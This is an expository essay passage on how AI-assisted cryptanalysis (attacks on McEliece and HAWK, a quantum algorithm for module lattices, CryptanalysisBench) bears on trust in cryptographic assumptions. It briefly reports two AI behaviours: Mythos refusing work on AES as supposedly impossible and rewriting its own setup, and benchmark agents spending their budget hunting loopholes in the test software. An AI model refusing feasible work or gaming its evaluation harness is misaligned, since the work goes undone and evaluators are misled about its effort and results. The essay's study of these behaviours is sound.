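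On 3 December, BSI warned more broadly that AI's rapid progress in mathematics makes cryptographic schemes harder to assess. The agency saw no immediate, widespread danger to standard encryption, but urged organisations to move to quantum-safe cryptography quickly (Presse Augsburg, *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*).

### Which assumption had survived

Eve can attack one-wayness either by decoding the public code as if it were random or by finding its secret structure. The scheme earned its reputation mainly because dozens of papers over six decades had barely reduced the work required for the first approach. By contrast, the estimated computation needed to recognise a mceliece348864 key fell from 2⁵²⁹ to 2¹¹⁴ between July 2024 and August 2026.

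Researchers had already studied the structure. The team's June report lists more than a dozen papers on algebraic attacks since 2010, and *The McEliece Cryptosystem After Nearly Five Decades* (Jafarzade Mojaveri and Khosravi, 2026) treats structural recovery as a separate line of research with its own history. Attacks had broken several compact variants of the scheme, but not the original Goppa codes. Much of this work is recent, though, and it was easy to dismiss because the known methods were slow. The mathematics behind the hold-out test is much older. Ivezic dates its main ingredients to 1878, 1936 and 1954. As with discrete logarithms in small characteristic, the attack came only when someone combined familiar tools in the right way.

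The security of HQC, the code-based scheme that NIST selected in March 2025, comes from the difficulty of decoding random quasi-cyclic codes, whose matrices consist of blocks of rotated rows, much like ML-KEM's. HQC's decoder is public and the scheme does not depend on a hidden code, so there is no secret curve to find with the hold-out attack. The long record of research on generic decoding is therefore more relevant to HQC than to McEliece's scheme, although an attacker might still find a way to exploit the rotations.

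## Attacks on structured lattices found by AI systems

AI played a supporting role in the attacks on McEliece's scheme. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude models a larger role by having them look for mathematical weaknesses themselves. Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme based on structured lattices. Unreleased models later found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but neither this algorithm nor the HAWK attack breaks a standard in use.

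### HAWK and the lattice isomorphism problem

In the lattice isomorphism problem, the attacker receives two lattices and has to find a rotation or reflection that turns one into the other. In HAWK, one of them is the grid of all points with d whole-number coordinates, where finding the point nearest to a target only takes rounding. The other is the same grid after a secret rotation, and the public key describes it by a basis that hides the grid's axes. To sign a message, Alice hashes it to a target and uses her secret to find a lattice point close to that target. Anyone can check the distance with the public key, but a forger doesn't know how to find a point that close.

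The public key contains only the inner products of the basis vectors. If Alice's secret basis is b₁ = (2, 1) and b₂ = (1, 1), she publishes b₁·b₁ = 5, b₁·b₂ = 3 and b₂·b₂ = 2. From these, Eve can calculate the squared length of any combination x·b₁ + y·b₂, which is 5x² + 6xy + 2y². The grid's axes are the combinations of length 1, here b₁ − b₂ and −b₁ + 2b₂. Eve can find them in two dimensions by trying small integers for x and y, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions. To keep its keys small, HAWK builds the basis from a two-by-two matrix of polynomials, so its lattice is a module lattice of rank 2.

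Mathematicians had already broken this rank-2 problem in other number systems. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, describes a 2024 attack that runs in heuristic polynomial time over totally real fields. It also presents a new attack that needs only one real embedding, a way of mapping the field into the real numbers. HAWK's field has none, because it contains a number whose n-th power is −1 for an even n, and no real number has that property.

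### The symmetry that Mythos found

An automorphism is a rotation or reflection that maps a lattice onto itself. Reversing every vector is a trivial example. As Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains, earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a nontrivial automorphism would permit an attack. They had not settled whether an attacker could find one for HAWK's lattice, and Mythos found one.

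The two-dimensional example shows why a symmetry helps. Suppose Eve discovers the map that leaves b₂ unchanged and sends b₁ to −b₁ + 3b₂. She can confirm from the public inner products that it preserves lengths and angles. In Alice's secret coordinates, it swaps the two axes. The map reverses the vector 2b₁ − 3b₂. Half the sum of b₂ and 2b₁ − 3b₂ is b₁ − b₂, which has length 1. Eve has found an axis by searching two one-dimensional lattices instead of a two-dimensional one. The attack on HAWK is more complicated, but it also reduces the search to a lattice of about half the dimension.

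| Version | Estimated steps to recover a key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

A computer performing a billion steps per second would complete 2³⁸ steps in under five minutes, and the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, the small version of the scheme. For HAWK-512, the attack would still take a billion such computers about ten million years.

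Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, although the exponents in the table fell by only 28% to 41%. More usefully, it says HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its former security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. The attack refuted the designers' security estimates at each key size, but its running time still grows exponentially, so it did not refute the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Anthropic says the attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes.

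HAWK had survived two rounds of public review over two years in NIST's competition. Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. Their supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Anthropic describes this role as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking.

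Luo separately developed an attack on HAWK with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so Mythos was not the only model that could help attack the scheme. Fernandez notes that the HAWK team had withdrawn the scheme from the competition by the end of October.

### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the main one gives quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices, where the inner product of any two vectors is a whole number, and for module lattices of small rank. These module lattices are built from polynomials of degree below n with the rule xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two. The rank is the number of such polynomials in each vector. ML-KEM uses n = 256 and ranks of 2, 3 and 4.

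The algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The 2017 quantum algorithm for ideal lattices did not extend to module lattices. If the new proof is correct, using a module lattice of small rank no longer protects against fast quantum attacks once n is large enough. A worst-case reduction could not restore that protection, because the algorithm would solve the affected versions directly.

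The qualification about n explains why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not in immediate danger. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, whereas both standards keep n at 256 and raise the rank k to increase security. A quasi-polynomial bound in n does not show how the running time grows with k.

A quasi-polynomial running time can also be enormous at n = 256. A hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^((log₂ n)⁴) steps, for example, would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps at n = 256. Finding a shortest vector in a rank-2 lattice of this degree, which has 512 dimensions, is usually estimated to take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps on a classical computer. Among powers of two, the quasi-polynomial algorithm would first be faster at n = 262,144, over a thousand times the degree that ML-KEM uses. Both methods would then take more than 2^100,000 steps.

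The attack also seems to require a very large number of operations at ML-KEM's size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside cryptographers, found that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, confirms the figure in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

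Several news reports dropped the superscript from 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a count of operations equal to about 1 followed by 301 zeros. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* gives the number as 21000 operations, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives it as "21000" qubits, which is also the wrong unit. A quantum computer performing a million operations per second would finish 21,000 operations in about a fiftieth of a second.

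### What the reviewers concluded

Anthropic showed its results to several of the cryptographers on 16 November, so the group's assessment of 30 November is preliminary. The members called the scale of the attack "galactic" and concluded that it needs far more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. They also expect someone to improve it soon. Those improvements would matter for the standards only if they reduced the computation needed at n = 256.

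Cloudflare's researchers published an analysis on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they wrote that the method would require quantum hardware far beyond what exists today. That is a much weaker claim than CIRG's, because breaking RSA with Shor's algorithm also requires hardware that nobody has built. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT was closer to CIRG's view when he told NPR that the attack matters only if there are quantum computers larger than the Earth.

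The reviewers were independent of Anthropic, but one of them, Lyubashevsky, works for IBM, which helped develop both standards. That connection doesn't make the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ figure suspect, because Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its own report, and a scheme's designers are often the people best able to judge an attack on it.

Anthropic said the algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and called it "a limited signal" that someone could later find weaknesses in them. Some cryptographers had doubts before any of these results appeared. In June 2026, Bernstein wrote on the cr.yp.to blog that no expert would now advocate basing security on ideal lattices, as the hardness proof for Ring-LWE does.

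Structured lattices also face conventional attacks, which need no quantum computer. IT-Administrator mentions recent ones that are slightly subexponential and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October, OpenAI was reasonably sure that its refutation did not affect encryption. The new attacks suggest that it does affect the growth rates cryptographers assume, even if no key in use is at risk.

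### The case for unstructured lattices

Anthropic said the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, the four papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and they also refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Results that connect problems can support a cryptosystem the way Regev's theorem does. CIRG agreed that findings in the papers strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured lattices.

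Anthropic reported finding no faster conventional attack on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem, structured or unstructured, and no faster quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG called this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers.

This evidence is weaker than the theorems because it depends on how hard the models searched. Anthropic stated that it had tested whether the new algorithm could threaten widely used schemes and that the algorithm could not. But neither that statement nor CIRG's assessment gives the number of approaches the models tried or how long they worked on each. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

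### The vector dihedral coset problem

Academic researchers have also used commercial models to look for attacks. In July, Aparna Gupte of MIT, in conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a quantum algorithm for a version of the dihedral coset problem in which the secret is a vector s of n numbers modulo q. As in Kuperberg's algorithm, a Fourier transform turns each quantum sample into a qubit with a known random label. Here the label is a vector a, and the qubit's state depends on ⟨a, s⟩/q.

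Researchers already had a fast method for when q is a power of two. Any n + 1 labels include some that add up to a vector of even numbers. The attacker combines the corresponding qubits into one whose label is that sum. The measurement may subtract some labels instead of adding them, but the result is still even. An even label reduces the problem from modulus q to modulus q/2. The attacker repeats this until each qubit reveals whether a sum of certain entries of s is odd or even.

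The method fails for other moduli because adding a label and subtracting it give different results modulo 3, for example. Gupte (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*, avoids this by using quantum states with p levels instead of two, where p is a prime factor of q. The secret affects level j through a polynomial in j. The algorithm removes this polynomial's terms modulo p one degree at a time, from degree p − 1 down to 2. Once only a linear term is left, the attacker can reduce the modulus by a factor of p.

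To remove the term of degree d, the algorithm needs numbers u₁, u₂ and so on, not all zero modulo p, for which u₁ᵈa₁ + u₂ᵈa₂ + … is zero modulo p. For p = 3 and d = 2, every square is 0 or 1 modulo 3, so the algorithm needs to choose labels that add up to zero modulo 3. For example, (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to (3, 3), which is zero modulo 3. Gábor Ivanyos and Miklos Santha had published a general method for finding such numbers in 2017. The whole algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if q is at most polynomial in n and all its prime factors are very small.

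ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is prime, so the algorithm does not apply to it directly. An attacker can often convert LWE equations to a different modulus by rounding, which makes the errors larger, but she would then have too few samples. The known reduction from LWE yields only polynomially many clean quantum states, and the algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many. By a simple count for n = 768 and q = 4,096, the older power-of-two method needs about 769¹¹, or 2¹⁰⁵, samples to produce a single useful qubit.

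Gupte therefore states that the result gives no new attack on LWE. For the original dihedral coset problem, where the secret is a single number, about log q samples contain enough information to determine the secret, but nobody has an efficient way to extract it. A mathematician could turn these algorithms into a threat to lattice cryptography by finding a method that needs only polynomially many samples or a reduction that supplies more states.

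*Cyclotomic Cosets* (Boucher, Fouque and Shen, 2026) independently presents a similar algorithm for powers of a single prime, using a different technique, and finds the same limit on samples. As with discrete logarithms in 2013, the near-simultaneous discoveries suggest that the result was within reach of existing methods. GPT-5.6 Sol may have brought it forward by only a few months. Gupte checked and simplified the argument over several more conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models, and takes full responsibility for its correctness.

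### How much these trials can show

Anthropic chose the targets for its July work and published the attacks that succeeded. HAWK was a promising choice because it depends on a problem that cryptographers introduced only in 2022. The other main target was AES, which is much better studied. Mythos's attack on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Anthropic also mentions improvements of less than a factor of ten against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. It doesn't list the schemes on which Mythos made no progress, so a success rate calculated from the published results would be too high.

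Failure in one run, or in a few, is also weak evidence that a problem is hard. Mythos at first refused to work on AES, responding that the existing attacks could not be improved. After a researcher replied that models tend not to try problems they judge impossible, Mythos rewrote its own working setup to look for new ideas. Over the following days, the researcher turned down its request to switch to an easier cipher. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it would have recorded a failure on a target that the same model later attacked successfully. With HAWK, one copy of Mythos dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work.

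Some of these attacks are easier to check than others. When an attack recovers a key, as the one on HAWK-256 does, others can verify it by testing the key. The AES attack cannot be run, and two Anthropic researchers who were not experts in cryptography spent nearly a month convincing themselves that a method Mythos had found in a week was correct.

The quantum algorithm can't be run either. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, says in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. Mathematicians can still check the proof, and Anthropic released a Lean formalisation of the main claims. Exame's *Claude descobre como atacar (em teoria) a criptografia do futuro* (2026) reports that AI models wrote the formalisation too, and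 that its documentation notes differences between statements. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Knodel's *How to Respond* (2026) adds that even a formally verified proof may not have the security consequences people attribute to it.

Outsiders can read the results but cannot repeat the search, because the November models are unreleased. A fixed set of targets could help. Anthropic and researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have released CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a model, so failures can be counted along with successes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models can do advanced mathematics, and perhaps another in not alarming customers who rely on encryption.

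The most serious results may be unpublished. According to thezvi, the US government's early December warnings followed non-public discoveries at both OpenAI and Anthropic that are separate from the four lattice papers.

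## What decades of failed attacks are evidence of

Cryptographers who trust factoring or lattice problems mostly do so because many able people have tried to solve them and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on m, the chance that every attempt so far would have missed an efficient algorithm if one existed. If none exists, every attempt had to fail, so by Bayes' rule the record of failures multiplies the odds that one exists by m. Someone who started at even odds and puts m at 1/20 should now think there is about a 5% chance that an efficient algorithm exists. If m is 9/10, the chance only falls to about 47%.

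m is small only if researchers made serious attempts, together tried the plausible strategies, and were willing to publish a success. Anyone who extends the argument to the future also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones.

Tests of AI agents provide a rare measurement of m. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 49 schemes that already had practical attacks. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest, failed to break seven of the schemes in two runs at each, so its m was 1/7. For GLM-5.2, the weakest, m was about 1/3. It is probably much higher for an attack that nobody has found, because people had already found all of these attacks and the models may have remembered some of them.

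### Who has tried

AI Frontiers estimates the size of the research community from submissions to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the field's main outlet for new papers. The archive received about 2,300 in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers and perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Many of them design schemes and rarely attack any. If 300 people have worked on lattices for 20 years and spent a fifth of their time looking for attacks, they have spent 1,200 person-years on the search. That figure is a guess, but even if the total were ten times higher, a company with 12,000 engineers would put in as many person-years in a single year.

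Competitions draw attention to new schemes but also spread it thin. NIST's post-quantum competition opened in 2017 with 69 submissions, so 300 attackers divided evenly among them would have meant about four per submission. In 2000, some reviewers of the five AES finalists complained that very little effort had gone into evaluating them compared with the 17 person-years IBM spent on DES, the previous standard.

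Citation counts are a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a scheme, because most people who cite a scheme want to build on it. In 2009 Craig Gentry presented the first system for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Bernstein points out in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) that Gentry's paper has more than 14,000 citations, yet a polynomial-time quantum attack breaks the system when it uses the standard choice of polynomials.

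At the other extreme, a scheme can go unbroken because hardly anyone has looked for an attack. SpoC, a cipher from NIST's lightweight competition of 2019–2023, had no published practical attack until Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found one that recovers the whole key with two queries. One version of SpoC skips its first scrambling step when the message and the data sent with it are both empty. From the answers to one empty query and one single-block query, an attacker can work out the cipher's internal state after a single scrambling step, then reverse that step to recover the key.

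Mythos 5 also broke KINDI, a lattice scheme from the 2017 competition. Its designers had left out a standard safety check because of a mistaken proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. In fact, slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key. Design flaws like this were rare. Fluri and colleagues tested 142 schemes for which they knew of no practical attack, or only a slow one. The models broke 14 at full strength, but ten of these had programming errors and two had gaps in their specifications. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in their design.

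Factoring has also interested people outside cryptography. In 1801 Gauss called it one of the most important problems in arithmetic, and number theorists still want a fast method. To find the ring of integers of a number field, for instance, they need the square factors of a very large number. But theorists did not define polynomial time until the 1960s, so most of the informed search for a fast algorithm is hardly older than RSA. Lattice reduction and decoding also have uses outside cryptography, but only cryptographers had much reason to ask whether anyone could recognise a disguised Goppa code. McEliece's long record of failed attacks ended on that question in 2026.

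### What the attempts covered

A thousand failed attacks that share a mistaken assumption may be little more evidence of hardness than one, as with discrete logarithms in small characteristic before 2013. Knowing the literature can make this problem worse. When Fluri and colleagues gave an agent the published attack on the signature scheme pqsigrm, it pursued the paper's key recovery, which takes a lot of computation, and missed a forgery that takes much less and that it had found without the paper.

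AI agents also tend to produce the same ideas. All five models broke the same 24 of the 49 schemes, and they differed more in whether they could finish an attack than in which weaknesses they found. Running a thousand copies of a model is therefore unlikely to produce a thousand different strategies.

The amount of effort can also be misleading. When the models faced full-strength schemes, they usually concluded that the scheme was secure, and most then used their remaining budget to look for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of scripted sessions for each such probe. Someone who counted only computing time would treat all of this as evidence that the schemes are strong.

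### Attacks that nobody published

An academic who found a fast factoring algorithm would become famous by publishing it, but an intelligence agency would gain more by keeping it secret. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, when they worked on DES in the 1970s, but outsiders first published it around 1990. In 2012, researchers who analysed the malware Flame found that it used an unpublished variant of a known attack on the hash function MD5.

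AI companies may now face the same choice. AI Frontiers suggests that the government might swear a company to secrecy if the company broke public-key encryption. The discoveries behind the US agencies' warning of December 2026 remain unpublished. Researchers also rarely publish their failures, so nobody can count the failed attempts that the argument relies on.

### Predicting survival from age

If a problem has survived T years and nothing else is known about it, a simple rule gives the chance that it survives at least t more:

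T / (T + t)

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the rule that something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The rule follows if the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. The chance that the past makes up at most a fraction X of that lifetime is then X, and setting X to T/(T + t) gives the formula. RSA has survived 49 years since 1977, so the rule gives it an 83% chance of surviving another ten years and a 50% chance of surviving another 49.

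*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this derivation fails once the age is known. The chance of surviving further then depends on prior beliefs about lifetimes, and the formula is right only if the chance of lasting at least T years falls in proportion to 1/T. Caves would use the formula only for things with no identifiable time scale. His example is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win, while assuming that they were as likely as any of the other 30 clubs to win each year gives 26%.

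Different starting beliefs can change the estimate substantially. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses a run of failures to forecast when researchers will build artificial general intelligence. Its forecast depends on the chance of success assigned to the first attempt. In one version of this method, assuming a 1% chance of breaking RSA in its first year gives a 94% chance that RSA will survive the next ten years, compared with 83% under Gott's rule.

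### Counting effort instead of years

Attacks come from work, so effort is a better unit than time. Epoch AI describes a version of the same forecasting method that counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the result is almost exactly Gott's rule with T and t measured in effort. Doubling the total takes 70 attempts, so the problem survives a doubling with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, that probability is 93%.

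Even without AI, RSA looks less safe when we count effort instead of years. Suppose the number of people looking for attacks has doubled every ten years since 1977. All the effort so far then equals only 14 years of work at today's rate. If that rate stays constant, the chance that RSA survives ten more years is 14/24, or 58%, compared with 83% when we count years.

Suppose AI systems supply as much effort each year as humans did in total before them. After one year, t equals T and the chance of survival is 1/2. After ten years, it is 1/11.

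These numbers ignore the possibility that no efficient algorithm exists, in which case the problem survives any amount of effort. If H is the probability of that, given everything known so far, the chance of survival becomes

H + (1 − H) · T / (T + t).

| Years from now | Counting calendar years | AI adds all past human effort every year | The same, with H = 50% | The same, with H = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
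| 1 | 98% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 91% | 17% | 58% | 92% |
| 10 | 83% | 9% | 55% | 91% |

The choice of H matters far more than the next few years of effort, and it can't be determined from the problem's age alone. Further failures would still be informative, since someone who starts with H = 50% and sees the problem survive ten such years should raise H to 92%.

The formula also treats all effort as interchangeable. AI agents that repeat one another's ideas add less than the same hours of independent work would. A system that can develop mathematics humans can't might add much more, because there may be algorithms that ordinary researchers could not find, however many worked on the problem.

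### How often new schemes fail

Competitions allow failure rates to be measured because their records include every candidate, even those people later forget. In November 2023 Bernstein published a count for the 69 submissions that NIST accepted into its post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version was easier to attack than AES-128. By that standard, researchers had broken 33 of the 69 (48%), including SIKE and Rainbow. They had broken 21 by the end of the first round in January 2019, and they broke 12 of the remaining 48 after that.

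These figures allow a rough test of Gott's rule. The 48 survivors had lasted about 14 months, so under the rule, each had a 14/72, or 19%, chance of lasting another 58 months, until Bernstein's count. 75% of them did. One explanation could be that about 70% of them were going to survive any amount of effort by attackers. Another could be that attackers lost interest in schemes that NIST had dropped. The second explanation has some support, because the submissions NIST chose for the second round failed at a higher rate, 36%.

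Other competitions had similar results. Researchers broke five of the 15 AES candidates within a year. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, leaving out most of the winners. Of these candidates, 51 (28%) have practical attacks. Winners can also be broken. The European project eSTREAM chose eight stream ciphers in 2008 and had to remove one five months later because of an efficient attack.

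Most of these failures happened early, so a scheme that has survived for decades is safer than a new one. But the old schemes people remember are a biased sample. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman's knapsack system looked about as promising as RSA. Textbooks now teach RSA as the standard example and mention knapsacks, if at all, as a warning. Anyone who judges 1970s assumptions by the ones still in use will overestimate how reliable they were as a group.

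The counts concern particular schemes, and many of the attacks exploited design mistakes without solving the underlying problem, so the counts are a poor guide to the risk that someone will find a fast algorithm for factoring or learning with errors. In *You Can't Rush Post-Quantum-Computing Cryptography Standards*, Schneier (2023) nevertheless expects attackers to break whatever NIST chooses sooner than anyone would like, because public-key schemes need the mathematical structure that ciphers avoid.

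A family of schemes can also appear to survive because its designers keep changing it. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) reports that some assumptions behind NIST submissions collapsed under scrutiny, and that designers adjusted their parameters to gain a larger safety margin. In his June 2026 post, Bernstein traces this process for lattices. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking its system in dimension 256 would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many later papers each cut a few bits from such estimates, and FrodoKEM, which builds on the 2010 design, had to use much larger dimensions. Two more speedups appeared in October and December 2025. Nobody has broken lattice encryption at its current sizes, but some earlier sizes have been broken.

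Bernstein wants users to combine ML-KEM with elliptic curves, and he has helped design competing schemes, so he has reasons to stress these failures. But others can check his counts, and the argument for combining systems holds even if lattices are as strong as their supporters believe.

### Silence and explained failure

Researchers can sometimes explain why a strategy fails, as they can for xedni calculus on elliptic curves. More capable attackers, even a million AI agents, would meet the same obstacle if they used the same strategy. If researchers have only run out of ideas, their failure is evidence only about people with similar ideas, and that evidence weakens as new attackers arrive.

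Much of the record for factoring is of the second kind. The number field sieve stops at L[1/3] because nobody knows how to make the numbers it tests much shorter. That obstacle limits one family of algorithms, but it gives no reason why a method that doesn't search for smooth numbers should fail.

A failed attack is often uninformative, as the working notes from Fluri and colleagues' agents show. On most of the schemes that had known attacks but went unsolved, the agent had identified the right weakness but ran out of time or budget before it had a working program. On a reduced version of the cipher SIMON, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly concluded that a differential or meet-in-the-middle attack was the right approach, but then went back to a general-purpose solver that never finished. Its failure is almost no evidence about whether either attack would have worked.

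Explanations of why attacks fail can also turn out to be too narrow. According to Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, attacks on ideal lattices have already overcome several supposed barriers. Kyber's designers cited earlier advances of this kind in 2017 when they chose module lattices of higher rank. Bernstein asks whether the barrier between rank 1 and higher ranks will be overcome next.

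## Which assumptions are trusted most and least

Cryptographers decide how far to trust an assumption by considering how long attackers have failed to refute it, how easily an error in it would be discovered, and whether anyone would have proposed it without a particular scheme to justify.

### Falsifiable assumptions

Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, a paper of 2003, imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has designed a new signature scheme. Her colleague Bob asks what assumption it depends on, and her answer amounts to the claim that nobody can forge its signatures. A security proof that starts from such an assumption is circular. Naor therefore grades assumptions by how easily someone could demonstrate that they are false. The designer publishes a challenge, and anyone who can break the assumption should be able to solve it:

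- Efficiently falsifiable: the challenge is short, and anyone can check a solution quickly. Factoring is an example.
- Falsifiable: the challenge may have to be very long if an attack works on only a small share of instances. The RSA problem, extracting e-th roots modulo N, is an example.
- Somewhat falsifiable: the checker may have to run the attacker's program. This applies to ciphers like AES, because the attacker can choose which messages to have encrypted.

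Even a factoring challenge needs some care. An attacker who can factor only one RSA modulus in a billion could refute the assumption, but she would almost certainly fail on a single published modulus. A list of several billion moduli would probably include one she can factor. Naor's shorter challenge consists of a hash function h and a value c, chosen so that several billion moduli hash to c. To solve it, she must find two primes p and q of the right length with h(pq) = c.

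Later authors usually give a simpler definition, under which an assumption is falsifiable if an efficient challenger can play a game with the attacker and decide at the end whether the attacker has won.

Falsifiability measures how easily an error in an assumption would show up, not how likely the assumption is to be wrong. Factoring gets a better grade than AES under Naor's scheme, although most cryptographers trust AES more. Naor lists this among the scheme's limits, since it doesn't account for the history of attacks.

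### Knowledge assumptions and the Gentry–Wichs theorem

Some assumptions, such as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, have no such game. This is the assumption that whoever outputs a pair (g^z, h^z) must know z. For example, with g = 2 and h = 16, working modulo 23, anyone can pick z = 3 and output g³ = 8 and h³ = 2. Formally, for every efficient program that outputs such pairs, another efficient program outputs the same pairs together with z. Refuting this would require presenting a program and proving that no efficient method can extract z from it. A challenger can check the pairs but cannot check that no such method exists.

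Designers use knowledge assumptions mainly for succinct arguments, which are very short proofs that, for example, someone has carried out a long computation correctly. In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed why falsifiable assumptions had not been enough. They considered non-interactive succinct arguments that work for every problem in NP. No black-box proof can base the security of such a system on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is already false. The theorem itself requires one-way functions that resist subexponential attacks. The proof goes roughly as follows:

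1. Suppose a reduction can use any attacker who proves false statements to win the challenger's game.
2. Imagine an attacker with unlimited computing power. She picks a false statement that looks like a true one and searches for a proof that the system accepts. Because proofs are so short, she can find one that looks like an honest proof.
3. Replace her with an efficient program that picks a true statement whose solution it knows and gives an honest proof. The reduction can't tell the difference.
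4. The reduction and this program together win the game efficiently, so the assumption was false.

The theorem doesn't cover reductions that use enough computation to tell true statements from false ones. In 2024, Brent Waters and David Wu used such a reduction to build succinct arguments from program obfuscation and other assumptions.

### Assumptions written to fit a proof

Goldwasser and Kalai consider falsifiability too weak a requirement, since "nobody can forge Alice's signatures" is also falsifiable. In their 2016 conference paper, they accept two kinds of assumption. In a search assumption, an efficient program generates a random puzzle, and another efficient program checks the answer. In a decision assumption, the attacker must tell apart samples from two distributions that a computer can efficiently generate. In both cases, the attacker receives an input and gives an answer, without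 choosing any queries. Above all, they want assumptions to be independent of the schemes that use them. In his notes for a 2013 panel, *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldreich urged cryptographers to learn from how complexity theorists treat conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

In 2010, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made the harsher criticism that designers were inventing complicated assumptions to make their proofs work, and that few people had tried to refute them. One of their targets was the q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen introduced in 2004 for a signature scheme. Under this assumption, an attacker who receives g, g^x, g^(x²) and so on up to g^(x^q) cannot feasibly find a number c together with g^(1/(x+c)). In the security proof, q is about the number of signatures that a forger sees, so the proof needs a stronger assumption as people use the scheme more.

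In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed that the extra powers help an attacker. In a group of prime order r, if r − 1 has a divisor d no larger than q, the attacker can find x in about √(r/d) steps instead of √r. With a 256-bit group and d near a million, this reduces 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁸. David Jao and Kayo Yoshida later used Cheon's method to attack the signature scheme itself. The loss is modest, but someone who had equated the assumption with the ordinary discrete logarithm problem would have overestimated the scheme's security. By Naor's standard, Boneh and Boyen's proof was still progress, because it based the scheme's security on a puzzle that a designer could publish instead of a game in which the forger chooses messages.

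### Standard and non-standard assumptions

Cryptographers have no official list of standard assumptions, but they usually call an assumption standard if it is short to state, many schemes rely on it, and many people have tried to refute it. The hardness of factoring is the clearest example, and LWE has also become standard since 2005.

The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is also standard, but only for suitable groups. The attacker sees g^a, g^b and a third element, and has to decide whether the third is g^(ab) or a random power of g. If the powers of g include every nonzero number modulo a prime, the attacker can do better than guess, because g^(ab) is a square whenever a or b is even. This happens three-quarters of the time, whereas a random power is a square only half the time. Designers avoid this problem by using a subgroup with a prime number of elements.

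Evasive LWE, which Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary proposed independently in 2022, is much less standard. The attacker has noisy equations sB + e with a secret s, and a matrix K with small entries for which BK = P. Multiplying by K gives noisy equations for P, namely sP + eK. The assumption is roughly that K has no other use. If sB + e and sP + e′ look random together, where e′ is fresh noise, then sB + e should still look random to someone who has K.

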